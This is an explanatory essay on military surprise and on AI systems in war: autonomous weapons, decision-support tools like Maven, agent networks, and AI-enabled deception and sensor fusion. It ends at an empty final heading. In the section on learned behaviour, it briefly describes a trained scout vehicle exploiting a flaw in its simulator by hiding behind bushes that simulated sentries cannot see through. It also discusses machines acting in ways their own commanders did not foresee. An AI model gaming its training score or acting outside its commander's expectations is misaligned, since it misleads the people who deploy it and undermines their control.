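# Surprise, initiative and unpredictable machine behaviour in war

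## Machines that act in military operations, and whom they can surprise

Armed forces have long used machines that act without a human at the controls, such as landmines. In the 2020s, AI systems also sort intelligence reports, propose targets, draft plans and drive vehicles across open country, and some weapons fire without further instruction from an operator. Occasionally one of these systems does something that nobody foresaw. Military writers have studied for centuries how to surprise an enemy, and a machine that does so may be welcome. But it may also surprise the officer who deployed it, and command, law and discipline all depend on officers knowing roughly what their own forces will do.

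### Doctrine, commanders, staffs and orders

Doctrine is what an armed force teaches its members, through manuals and official guidance, about how to fight. Doctrine guides their judgement more than it binds them, and senior officers revise it. It lets units that have never met work together, because each knows roughly how the other will approach a task. Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff of the US Army, issued new doctrine titled "How the Army Fights" in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *LaNeve Nominated Army Chief of Staff, Evans as Vice Chief* (2026).

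A commander is the officer who has legal authority over a force and is responsible for what it does. In a battalion (some hundreds of soldiers) or any larger unit, the commander has a staff of officers who collect information, work out possible courses of action, estimate how the enemy might respond to each, and turn the commander's choice into an order.

The order sets out the situation, what subordinate units must achieve, how the parts of the force fit together, how units will be supplied and who commands whom. It normally includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the order no longer fits the situation. Orders are useful largely because they coordinate units. For example, an artillery battery can shell a ridge until six o'clock because the infantry have orders to stay off it until ten past six. If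 the infantry arrive early, even for good reasons, their own side's artillery may kill them.

### Weapons, decision-support systems and agents

AI systems can do part of the staff's work, part of the work of the units that receive the order, or some of both.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This is in substance the US military's definition, and according to Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, many other states, the International Committee of the Red Cross and many scholars share it. Government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention agreed on similar wording in 2026, though only for lethal systems. As Lundgren and Wood point out, the definition includes landmines, missile interceptors and the missiles that home in on enemy radars, some of them decades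 old. Read literally, it would also cover a combat dog. Britain's Ministry of Defence once used a narrower definition, which limited "autonomous" to systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and so allowed the ministry to declare that it had no such weapons.

The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships is an autonomous weapon. In automatic mode, its radar finds an incoming missile, its computer tracks the missile, and the gun fires without a sailor's command, though a sailor can stop it.

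Newer machines come close to meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, in Tom's Hardware, describes an October 2026 trial in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent four driverless ground vehicles across a range at Fort Knox in Kentucky. An operator received a tip about a simulated threat, with satellite images, and sent the vehicles to investigate. One scouted ahead with a small flying drone on board while three waited behind. Others then moved up to give cover, the operator's side fired a simulated rocket at a target some 300 yards from the vehicles, and the last vehicle came over a ridge to inspect the field. The vehicles did all the moving and detecting by themselves, but they don't count as autonomous weapons because a human had to approve every shot. Removing that requirement would probably depend more on new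 orders and new software than on a new vehicle.

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or proposes targets and plans for a human to decide on. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which draws satellite images, drone video and other reports together on one display and marks possible targets. It is one of two digital programs that the Department of War's Super Intelligence Office supports, according to a short description of the office that Soldier Systems Daily, a news site on military equipment, published in 2026. (The Department of War is the name that the US Department of Defense has used since 2025.)

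Software of this sort does not fire weapons, but it can influence what humans fire at. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that humans gradually shift from making decisions to supervising them. At first, the system gathers data and makes recommendations, and the human judges. As the system takes over more of the ranking and filtering, the human works from what the system lets through and has less and less time to think. The essay relies on general observation and reports no experiment, so it does not establish how far this shift goes in a working headquarters.

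An AI agent is an AI model joined to tools and memory so that it can carry out multi-step tasks by itself, such as searching a database, running another program on the result and writing up what it finds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* presents one such system, which builds on the Palantir technology behind Maven. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department states that Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets, which makes it a decision-support system built from agents. But the department's list of AI projects says the same project ranges "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Both descriptions come from the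 department fielding the system, and both can be true if the agents work on every step except the decision to strike.

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, another program on trial, would put one operator in charge of a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. The Pentagon opened a competition for it in January 2026, with up to $100 million in awards. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, the operator would say or type what they want, and the software would direct the vehicles to do it. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group when the competition opened, said that commanders should be able to set effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language. That is close to the "higher-level intent" of the old British definition. This software is even harder to categorize, because whether it counts as a planning tool, an agent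 or part of a weapon depends on what the vehicles carry and who approves the shots.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Adoption is quick. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, the US Army delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects" to units including 11 of its divisions between early 2026 and late November of that year. These are small drones that soldiers launch to scout, jam or strike. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer.

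The United States rarely creates combatant commands. It has 11, each responsible for a region or a task, and set up the most recent, Space Command, in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Before Hegseth announced his plan, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already included a four-star command for robot warfare in its draft of the annual defence bill, as Novelly (2026) reported in June in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Hegseth based his own case on the speed of change. In the speech covered by MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he said Ukraine had shown that no one type of drone wins wars and that a force needs a system built to adapt.

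In early December 2026 the Autonomous Warfare Command was still a plan. Vincent obtained a 30 November memo by the heads of Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The project's heads aim to have a nominee for commander by 7 January and an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

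A new combatant command also needs an act of Congress, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in the annual defence bill looks tenuous. The start-up money was to come from a separate budget bill, whose passage was already in doubt in October, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. By the end of November, Defense Daily found, Republicans expected the administration's $350 billion defence budget bill to stall before Democrats take over both chambers in January. If Congress passes no new law, the Agincourt memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already holds. Some version of the command may therefore appear in 2027 with less authority and money than he announced.

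The Army's pursuit of autonomous systems has been uneven too. LaNeve renamed its Futures and Concepts Command in October to include autonomous systems in the title, yet by September the service had decided to turn its experimental drone battalion back into ordinary infantry. MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates LaNeve to Lead Army Amid Autonomous Systems Push* reports the Army's explanation that the battalion was always temporary.

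Officers learn what to expect from a unit by working with it. When a force keeps changing its machines, each new version of the software makes part of that experience out of date.

### Learned and programmed behaviour

How much experience an officer needs depends on how engineers built the system. In a programmed system, people write the rules for how it responds. A simple air-defence program might contain a rule to fire the gun at any object that approaches the ship above a set speed and is on course to hit it. Such programs can still surprise people because rules interact and programmers make mistakes, but an engineer can usually find the lines of code responsible afterwards.

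A trained system's behaviour comes from a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, many billions of them in the biggest models. To train it from data, engineers feed it examples, such as photographs with the tanks already marked. A procedure measures how far each answer is from the right one, shifts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. To train it by trial and error, engineers let the system act in a simulator and give it a score. The procedure then shifts the numbers to make actions that led to high scores more likely.

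Engineers choose the training examples, the scoring method and when to stop training, but nobody specifies how the system will respond to a particular tank under a particular tree. The numbers set during training determine that response. Nobody can reliably predict the response by inspecting those numbers, so the engineers have to run the system to find out.

A scout vehicle trained in simulation, with a high score for reaching a position unseen, may learn to use a stream bed that no human planner had considered. It may just as easily learn to hide behind thin bushes because the simulated sentries cannot see through them, and then do the same in front of real sentries with thermal cameras. The same training process produces both habits, and both earn high scores in the simulation.

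Engineers usually fix a system's parameters before it goes into the field. Lundgren and Wood judge that a system that kept learning in use almost certainly could not go through the testing a weapon needs before a force may field it. They treat this as a reason to keep such learning out of the basic definition of autonomy. A system with fixed parameters can still be unpredictable for several reasons, one of which is that it meets situations no tester tried.

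Autonomy and learning are separate properties. A landmine is autonomous but involves no learning, while an image-recognition model in a headquarters gets its abilities from training but controls no weapon.

### Expected by whom?

A machine-generated action is an act, or a plan for one, whose details were chosen by an AI system and not by any human. Such an action may be unexpected to the enemy, to the commander on the machine's side, to both or to neither. The examples in the table are invented. In each, a commander has ordered four robot vehicles to reach a bridge and watch it.

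| | Their own commander expects it | Their own commander does not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy expects it | The vehicles come down the main road in daylight, as planned, and the enemy is watching the road. | The vehicles halt in front of a painted board. The enemy has studied a captured one and put the board there to stop them. |
| The enemy does not expect it | The vehicles cross a marsh at night. The commander chose the marsh because the enemy had left it unguarded. | The vehicles leave their route, follow a disused railway and come out behind the enemy's guns. |

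In the table, a commander "expects" an action if it falls within the range of things they had in mind when they gave the order. This is a loose sense of the word, because no commander foresees every step a subordinate takes. A platoon leader who picks a different hedge to crawl behind does not surprise anyone. The edge of the range is often blurred, and much of the argument about machines is over where to draw it.

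Commanders who follow doctrine try for actions like the night crossing of the marsh, which they expect and the enemy does not. They try hardest to avoid cases like the painted board, where the enemy knows their machine better than they do. It is harder to say what an action is worth when neither side expected it, as with the disused railway.

The enemy has no defence ready, which is the purpose of surprise. But the commander also has no reserve ready to send through the gap, has not warned the neighbouring unit, and may have a battery under orders to shell that same railway at dawn. The route alone does not determine whether the vehicles open the way to the bridge or are destroyed by their own side's fire.

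Who is surprised depends largely on when the commander learns of the machine's choice. If the railway route first appears as a proposal on a planning screen, it surprises the staff, but they can check it, warn the neighbouring units and move the artillery, so that only the enemy is surprised when the action begins. This holds only if somebody examines the proposal, and the supervisor Annett and Giordano describe, who is short of time and used to the system being right, may simply approve it. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has no such time to prepare, because he or she learns of the choice from its effects. With an agent, the timing varies from task to task, because the agent may take dozens of small steps between human checks and the unforeseen step can be any of them.

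## Surprise in military theory

US joint doctrine describes surprise as acting at a time, in a place or in a manner for which the enemy is unprepared. Being unprepared is different from not knowing the attacker's plans. A garrison may not know which night an attack will come, but if half its soldiers stand guard every night, the uncertainty does it little harm. A government may have read the enemy's plan in full and still have too few troops at the border to stop the attack.

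*Tales of the Unexpected Russian Surprise?*, an article on Soviet and Russian military thinking, quotes a definition by the American analyst Mark Cancian that gives more weight to psychology. Cancian says surprise occurs when events are so contrary to the victim's expectations that the opponent gains a major advantage. He found that surprise is rarely complete. In most of his cases, the victim had some idea of what was coming but could not decide in time, or acted too late to prepare properly.

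### How surprise helps an attacker

Defenders put their troops, guns and reserves where they expect an attack. When the attack comes somewhere else, the first reports are confusing, and commanders may disbelieve them or wait for more. By the time they send orders, the situation may have changed. Meanwhile, the attacker fights only the defenders who are nearby and ready.

Luttwak argues in *Strategy* that surprise is more than one advantage among many, because it briefly and partly removes the main difficulty of war, a living enemy who works to undo whatever one does. While surprise lasts, he writes, the conduct of war becomes "mere administration". Wirtz, in *Theory of Surprise*, gives the example of a column driving to its objective. Its arrival time depends only on distance and speed, because the surprised enemy has not blown the bridges or aimed artillery at the road.

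The effect of surprise wears off quickly. The first wave of Japanese aircraft over Pearl Harbor in December 1941 seems to have suffered few losses. By the time the second wave left, about two hours later, the Japanese had lost 29 aircraft, even though the first wave had already damaged the island's defences.

Secrecy and deception help an attacker achieve surprise. Secrecy keeps the enemy from learning what is coming. An attacker nearly always needs some secrecy, but an enemy who has learned nothing may still be on guard. Deception gives the enemy something false to believe. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies had German spies under their control report that the main force would land at the Pas de Calais, and the Germans still expected it there after the Allies had landed in Normandy. An attacker can also achieve surprise without deception, for instance by moving faster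 than the enemy thought possible.

Randomness differs from surprise. A general who tosses a coin to choose between two roads makes the choice impossible to foresee. *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of Luttwak's book in *Reason*, points out that game theorists have a use for such methods. But the general gains nothing from the coin toss if the enemy has strong forces on both roads.

### From Sun Tzu to current doctrine

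*The Art of War*, an ancient Chinese treatise traditionally attributed to Sun Tzu, treats deception as the basis of warfare and advises generals to attack where the enemy is unprepared and appear where he does not expect them. It also pairs an ordinary force, which engages the enemy and holds his attention, with an extraordinary one that wins the battle.

The Prussian general Clausewitz was more doubtful in *On War* (1832). He agreed that some attempt at surprise underlies every operation, because an army can hardly gather superior numbers at the decisive point if the enemy sees them coming and gathers his own. Surprise also weakens the enemy's courage and unity, so that his subordinate leaders start to act separately. But Clausewitz thought surprise was seldom remarkably successful.

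Clausewitz's main reason for doubting that surprise often achieves much is that it gets harder as the operation gets larger. A small force can gain a night's march on the enemy and seize a road or a hill. An army preparing for a campaign needs months to fill its depots and then has to make long marches, whose purpose the enemy can guess. The surprises that are easy to carry out therefore tend to achieve little. Energy alone does not solve the problem. In 1813 Napoleon twice turned suddenly from Dresden against the Prussian commander Blücher, and only lost time and tired his troops. A year later he caught Blücher's army strung out over three days' march and beat it piece by piece, but he had not known that it was strung out, and Clausewitz attributes the victory partly to luck.

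Clausewitz did allow for a few great strategic surprises, such as Napoleon's crossing of the Alps in 1800. They have become more common since. Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the American and British governments, notes that Clausewitz discounted strategic surprise in the conditions of his own era and that it has been popular over the past century. Railways, engines and aircraft shortened the months of visible preparation that Clausewitz thought made large operations hard to conceal. However, CSIS's *The Challenge of Military Surprise in an Open World* argues that satellites and drones now make preparations easier to see.

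Basil Liddell Hart, a British officer who fought in the First World War and then wrote about strategy, based his theory of the "indirect approach" on avoiding the expected. He argued that a commander should choose the line of least expectation and follow the line of least resistance. A force should advance in a way that threatens several objectives at once, so that the enemy spreads out to cover them all and is weak at each. The aim is to upset the enemy's balance, mental as well as physical, before the main fight begins.

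Soviet writers took surprise at least as seriously. *Tales of the Unexpected Russian Surprise?* distinguishes three Russian terms they used. *Siurpriz* is the general idea, *neozhidannost* is an unexpected tactical act, such as an attack from an unforeseen direction, and *vnezapnost* is an event at the operational level that the enemy command had not thought possible. In 1984 Lt. Gen. Vasily Reznichenko argued that the role of surprise had drastically increased and that it could allow a force to rout a stronger enemy with the fewest possible losses. Memories of the German attack of 1941 contributed to this view, as did the wish to defeat NATO before either side used nuclear weapons. The Soviet standard for success was modest, requiring only that NATO remain unaware of an attack until it was too late to respond effectively.

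US and British doctrine list surprise among the principles of war, and NATO lists it among its principles for joint operations. Such lists encourage officers to claim surprise whether or not they achieved it. Wirtz notes that American planners said they had surprised their opponents in Iraq in 1991 and in Afghanistan in 2001, though both campaigns followed very public deployments and diplomacy.

### What surprise costs

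Commanders often do the obvious thing, even though surprise is valuable. Luttwak's explanation starts with a force that can advance by either of two roads, one broad, direct and paved, the other narrow, winding and unpaved. In peacetime the force would take the first, but in war the enemy can also see which road is better and will probably block it. The bad road may then be the better choice, because the enemy is less likely to expect an advance along it.

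Taking a longer route to surprise the enemy tires the attacker's soldiers, wears out vehicles and uses up fuel, and some of the force arrives late or not at all. Other ways to achieve surprise have similar drawbacks. Troops fight less effectively at night, and an attack launched early begins before preparations are finished. Decoys take up resources, and ships sent out as a feint may contribute nothing to the battle.

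Secrecy can also hamper the side that relies on it. In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue its diplomats held captive in Iran. Security was so strict that the army, air force and marine units never rehearsed together. They met for the first time at Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert, with different procedures and an unclear chain of command. The mission failed, and Luttwak counts the lack of joint rehearsal as one of the reasons.

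Surprise is worthwhile when it weakens the enemy's reaction more than it weakens the attacker. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Attacker's choice | Attacking vehicles that reach the fight | Defending vehicles ready for them | Attackers per defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good road, where the enemy is waiting | 100 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Bad road, and surprise succeeds | 80 | 20 | 4.0 |
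| Bad road, and surprise fails | 80 | 60 | 1.3 |
| Mountain track, with 90 vehicles used as decoys elsewhere | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

The last row shows Luttwak's limiting case, in which an attacker who devotes nearly all his resources to misleading the enemy is certain to surprise him but will probably still lose.

The middle rows show that the bad road is a gamble, because the attacker arrives with fewer vehicles whether or not surprise succeeds but benefits only if it does. On a simple average of the ratios, the bad road is the better choice if surprise succeeds more than one time in eight. Luttwak would distrust that calculation because it counts only the missing vehicles. Soldiers who were promised an easy advance and meet a prepared enemy also lose confidence, and they have to fight at once in that state. He cites the French offensive under General Nivelle in 1917, which wrecked the army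 that carried it out, and the German attack at Kursk in 1943, where Soviet intelligence had uncovered the plan and the defenders had laid minefields and several belts of anti-tank guns.

### Handel's risk paradox

Luttwak's account leaves open how likely surprise is to succeed. Michael Handel, who taught at the US Naval War College and wrote widely on intelligence failures, argued that this depends partly on how reckless the plan looks. He reasoned that the riskier a move seems, the less the enemy expects it, which makes the move less risky.

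Wirtz has filled in some of the steps that Handel left unstated. Suppose a weak force plans an attack that would be suicidal against an alert defender. The stronger side hears rumours of the plan and works out how the attack would go. It naturally assumes that its own troops will be awake and fighting, in which case the attack would fail. It concludes that the enemy would not try anything so foolish and discounts the rumours. It therefore leaves its troops at their usual level of readiness, and the attack meets far less resistance than the stronger side had assumed.

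This also suggests that the weaker side will risk the most on surprise. It cannot reach its goals against an alert opponent, so a plan that leaves the opponent unable to react for a few hours is very tempting. A strong side can rely on wearing the enemy down and sometimes prefers to announce its intentions. In 2001, for example, the United States threatened the Taliban with war unless they handed over the al-Qaida leaders.

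The paradox cannot be taken literally, because it would then make the most reckless plan the safest. Luttwak also distinguishes the risk from enemy resistance from the risk that an operation will fail through breakdowns, delays and misunderstandings. Only the first shrinks when the enemy stops paying attention. The robot vehicles in the earlier example might meet no sentries in the marsh at night and still sink. The second risk usually grows as a plan becomes more elaborate, so a very daring plan may remain very dangerous even if the enemy is inattentive.

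Even a successful surprise does not guarantee that the enemy will react as hoped. In September 1962 the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would not place missiles in Cuba because doing so would be too risky. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did it anyway. But his advisers had warned him that the American reaction would wipe out any gain, and they were largely right.

### Why warnings fail

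Victims of surprise have often received warnings. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, use past cases to give several reasons why warnings fail. The attacker may have disguised preparations as an exercise, as Russia did before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Leaders may be busy with other matters. Agencies may each hold part of the evidence but fail to share it, as happened before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Analysts may also see the preparations but assume that no attack will follow. In early 1968, American analysts detected a Communist build-up in South Vietnam but did not expect a major offensive during Tet, the lunar new year holiday.

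The American political scientist Richard Betts argued that better intelligence cannot eliminate surprise. Warnings are usually ambiguous, and most of them come to nothing. Responding to every warning is expensive and may provoke the other side, but a government that ignores the ones that look weak will eventually ignore a true one. Betts placed much of the blame on the leaders who decide how to respond to intelligence, and less on the people who collect it.

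Most of these problems occurred together when Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) collects what had become public by the following spring. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", at least a year before the attack, but the military dismissed it as unrealistic. In July 2023 an Israeli analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of the plan, and intelligence officers with the units on the border received that report. Soldiers who monitored the fence repeatedly reported that Hamas was rehearsing how to breach it. Hamas used couriers and secure landlines for its real preparations, and its members used systems that it knew Israel had compromised to talk about a decision not to resume fighting.

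Israeli officials did not really dispute that Hamas was planning and training, but they doubted it could carry out the plan. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence judged that Hamas could breach the barrier in a few places at most, and the army apparently had no plan for dealing with a large-scale surprise attack. On the day, about 4,000 attackers broke through at some 30 points. The units guarding the border were at half strength because of a Jewish holiday and the Sabbath. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages.

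Wirtz thinks the Israelis judged the military balance correctly but made the mistake of considering how Hamas would fare against an alert army. Hamas had designed its plan for an army that was not alert. This explanation fits Handel's paradox closely, but it may be too neat. Armed groups draw up many ambitious plans they never attempt, and officers who dismiss such plans are usually right. Wirtz also notes that the full record may not be available for years or decades.

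### Being ready to exploit surprise

According to Wirtz, Hamas's main objective was to take and hold the land between Gaza and the West Bank, but its advance petered out about halfway, near Ofakim, even though hardly any organised force stood in its way for a few hours. He suspects that the plan's weak point was transport and supply, since the attackers could not cover the distance in one day. Israel then recovered and began a long war against Hamas in Gaza.

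Surprise therefore helps the side that causes it only if that side is ready to exploit it, and all the theories in this section depend on this condition. Surprise gives the attacker a period of weak resistance. To use it, a commander needs to know that it has begun, have forces available, and reach the objective before the enemy recovers. Clausewitz saw the same problem in plans for night attacks, which look irresistible on paper because the planner imagines an enemy in complete confusion and an attacker prepared for everything. In his chapter on surprise, he adds that if the attacker surprises the enemy with a mistaken move, the enemy may hit back, because the mistake gives him the means. He allowed that even a bad move sometimes succeeds because the shock leaves the enemy too shaken to respond.

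The Russian landing at Hostomel shows how an attacker can be surprised too. On the morning of 24 February 2022, Russian helicopters carried troops to Antonov airport, 12 miles from Kyiv, to secure the runway so that aircraft could bring in a larger force to take the capital. *Tales of the Unexpected Russian Surprise?* recounts that Ukrainian National Guard conscripts put up a hasty defence, shot down helicopters with shoulder-fired missiles and placed obstacles on the runway. The Russians had failed to suppress the air defences and had not expected so much resistance. They called off the second wave, and the fighting left the runway unusable. The article quotes a description of the invasion's first 72 hours as a time of "shock and mutual surprise". Hostomel is imperfect evidence of how surprise affects an attacker, because the Ukrainians might have defeated a better-prepared landing too.

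The German gas attack near Ypres on 22 April 1915 achieved a surprise that the Germans were not prepared to exploit. German troops released chlorine from thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry it over the French trenches. The French had no protection against it, and their line collapsed, which opened a gap several kilometres wide. But the German high command had regarded the attack largely as a trial of the weapon and had not expected it to work so well, so it had kept few reserves behind it. The infantry advanced behind the gas, stopped at nightfall and dug in, and Canadian and British troops filled much of the gap overnight.

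But an army can profit from a surprise that nobody intended. At Liegnitz in 1760, Frederick the Great of Prussia moved his army overnight because, by his own account, he disliked its position. The Austrian general Laudon, who was advancing to attack, ran into the Prussians where he did not expect them and lost 10,000 men and 70 guns. Clausewitz attributes much of this to chance. But Frederick had ordered the move, so he knew where his army was, and it could fight as soon as Laudon appeared.

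## Whether AI makes surprise harder or easier

Satellites, drones and software that searches their data may make large operations as hard to conceal as Clausewitz thought they were. But software can also help an army hide, and an army that relies on software may become easier to predict or fool.

### The transparent battlefield

Predictions that armies will soon have nowhere to hide are older than today's AI. Around 2000, the American admiral Bill Owens predicted that US commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone" (quoted in Geist and Blumenthal 2019, *Military Deception*), but two decades later they still could not.

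The war in Ukraine revived the idea of a transparent battlefield. Valery Zaluzhny, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until 2024, has described a zone of death 10 to 15 kilometres deep along the front and blames it on complete transparency. Michael Posey and Chase Metcalf, who teach at the US Army War College, quote him in Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025). Some analysts go further and think large manoeuvres have become impossible. Posey and Metcalf disagree, but they concede that the long war of attrition gives this view some support.

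Software matters because sensors collect far more than people can look at. A program can compare each satellite picture with the one before and flag new vehicle tracks in a wood. It can also combine reports from different sensors, which engineers call fusion. A blurred shape on radar, a burst of radio traffic and a phone video of a convoy may each mean little alone. If software shows that all three came from the same valley within an hour, an analyst may have found a tank battalion. An attacker who gathers a large force will leave many such traces.

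But an army may see where the enemy's forces are without knowing what they are for. Fuel trucks behind the front may mean an attack, an exercise or the relief of a tired unit. Maj. Charlie Phelps, an American special forces officer, argues for the Modern War Institute that an army can still hide its purpose even when it can no longer hide its presence. Before the ground war of 1991, Iraqi observers noticed fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new tent camps west of Kuwait, where the Americans were about to launch their main attack. According to Posey and Metcalf, Iraqi leaders dismissed these as routine rotations or exercises. They expected an assault on Kuwait itself, a belief the Americans and their allies had encouraged with fake radio traffic and rehearsals for a landing from the sea.

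An experiment with older software suggests how hard it is to infer an enemy's purpose. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes trials of RAID, an American military program for predicting enemy moves. In the first phase, the team playing the enemy attempted nine feints. The software identified four and a human staff identified three, a difference too small to mean anything. Both missed more than half of the feints even though no forces were hidden.

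Current software might do better, since the test was small and the program is old. A feint also tends to lack things a real attack needs, such as field hospitals and ammunition stocks, so a program that checks for them could expose it. The deceiver would then have to fake those as well, which would take more resources.

Troops can still achieve surprise on a small scale, even on the closely watched front in Ukraine. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Behind the Russian lines, drones dropped loudspeakers that played recorded Ukrainian voices to falsely suggest soldiers were there. Dozens of unmanned ground vehicles then attacked elsewhere, with drones overhead, and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the line. The Russians had not expected an attack there and had never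 faced one of that kind.

### AI as a tool for deception

Geist and Blumenthal argue that AI may help those who hide more than those who search. They say that armies have practised deception too haphazardly for it to dominate war, despite its usefulness. British planners in the Second World War worked much like students preparing a hoax. Commanders also hesitated to commit troops and equipment to a trick that the enemy might see through. Software could make the planning more systematic and reduce the resources needed to produce false signals.

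One method of making fakes trains two programs against each other. The first produces fakes, the second learns to distinguish them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that armies could use this method to imitate the radar or radio signatures of real equipment. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) considers pictures of rocket launchers. Image generators often give vehicles the wrong number of axles, but a generator that works from the outline of a real launcher makes fewer such mistakes. An army could then publish pictures of launchers it does not own. An enemy with satellites can check the location shown, so such fakes probably work best on people who rely on public sources.

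Ryan and Singer distinguish two aims of deception. A deceiver can make one wrong answer look attractive, as the Allies did with the Pas de Calais in 1944, or leave the enemy with too many possible answers. Decoys serve the second aim, but only if they fool the software that sorts them, so a large number of poor decoys may achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that an army has 20 real launchers and 180 decoys, and the enemy has 50 missiles, each of which destroys its target. If the enemy cannot tell launchers from decoys, he will destroy five launchers on average. If his software classifies nine objects in ten correctly, its target list will hold 18 launchers and 18 decoys, and he can destroy all 36.

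In January 2026 the American research institute RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a broader assessment by Burdette (2026) and six colleagues. They divide warfare into four contests and consider how AI could shift the balance in each. The contests are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. The team calls its assessment preliminary. The study is conceptual, and its conclusions about hiding are forecasts.

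RAND expects AI to make forces easier to find, because software will quickly fuse data from a growing number of sensors. But it concludes that better hiding could offset much of this improvement and leave the contest between hiding and finding unsettled. According to the key findings, which Homeland Security Newswire reprinted, this depends on armies investing in deception and developing new ways to practise it. RAND recommends that the United States fund new AI tools to deceive an enemy's AI-enabled sensors.

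The reasoning depends on what the report calls "fog of war machines", a term Geist and Blumenthal had used in 2019. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, such a program would direct physical and electronic decoys, move troops while no satellite was overhead and generate false radio traffic. It would also reveal real units on purpose when that added to the confusion.

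The enemy's software would then have to decide which sensor reports belong to which object. If three sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports, and every decoy adds more. Computer scientists class this problem as NP-hard, which means no known method always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows. RAND infers that extra computing power cannot guarantee the enemy an answer in time.

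That inference is weaker than it sounds, because airlines also face NP-hard problems when they schedule crews, and approximate methods usually give them good enough answers. Geist and Blumenthal accept that existing fusion systems work fairly well when there is little clutter, but they object that performance drops quickly as clutter increases and that a deceiver may learn to exploit the approximations. RAND's argument that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have is stronger. But this limits the hider too, who seldom knows everything the enemy's sensors recorded or whether the enemy believed it. The 2026 report also does not independently confirm the earlier argument, because Edward Geist helped to write both.

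AI may help forces both find and deceive each other in the same battle. Phelps imagines an American headquarters in the Pacific whose AI-enabled command system shows a crippled Chinese destroyer. The staff break three days of radio silence to arrange a strike. The ship is an empty hull with heaters, radar reflectors and recorded distress calls, and a Chinese AI network uses the American transmissions to locate the headquarters and destroy it. Each step in this fictional scenario relies on a familiar technique.

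### Kursk and the strikes on Iran

On 6 August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed the border into Russia's Kursk region and met weak resistance, although drones and satellites had watched the area for more than two years. Posey and Metcalf explain that Ukraine let only a handful of senior officers plan the operation and moved units towards the border under the pretext of training or exchanging equipment. Earlier raids in the area, and rumours that Russia might attack from there, gave the movements other plausible explanations. Ukraine also spread the message that it could not launch an offensive before 2025, which many people already believed.

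Documents that Ukrainian troops captured during the operation indicate that Russian units had warned for months of a possible attack across the border, including one towards Sudzha, the town that the Ukrainians took. As before Hamas's attack in 2023, people on the defending side had described roughly what was coming, but their superiors did not prepare well enough to stop it.

Kursk therefore counts against the claim that sensors have ended surprise. But when the attack began, Ukraine used air defences and electronic jamming to blind Russian reconnaissance and disrupt Russian command, so it evidently thought Russian sensors would be dangerous if left alone. Posey and Metcalf give AI no role in their explanation, though either side may have used it. The case is better evidence about sensors and commanders than about software. A program might have raised the alarm earlier, but Russian commanders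 would still have had to believe it.

The American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites on 22 June 2025 are a different kind of test, because the attack itself was not very surprising. Israel had been bombing Iran for more than a week, and President Trump had publicly discussed joining. Satellite pictures from the days before showed trucks at Fordow, one of the sites, so the Iranians may have been preparing for a strike.

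The United States concealed the time and direction of the attack. Several B-2 bombers flew west from Missouri over the Pacific, where amateur flight trackers followed them and news organisations reported their progress. Seven others flew east with little radio contact and dropped the bombs. The Pentagon said that the western group was a decoy known to only a very small number of planners. It also said that Iranian fighters did not take off and that Iran's air defences apparently never detected the bombers.

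It is hard to say how much the decoys contributed, because the B-2 is difficult to detect on radar and Israel had already destroyed many of Iran's air defences. But the operation shows how a deceiver can use public data. If Iranian analysts had used software to search flight-tracking sites, it would have found the western bombers too. That finding would have been accurate, but the analysts would have been wrong to assume that those bombers were the strike force.

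### When both sides consult the same model

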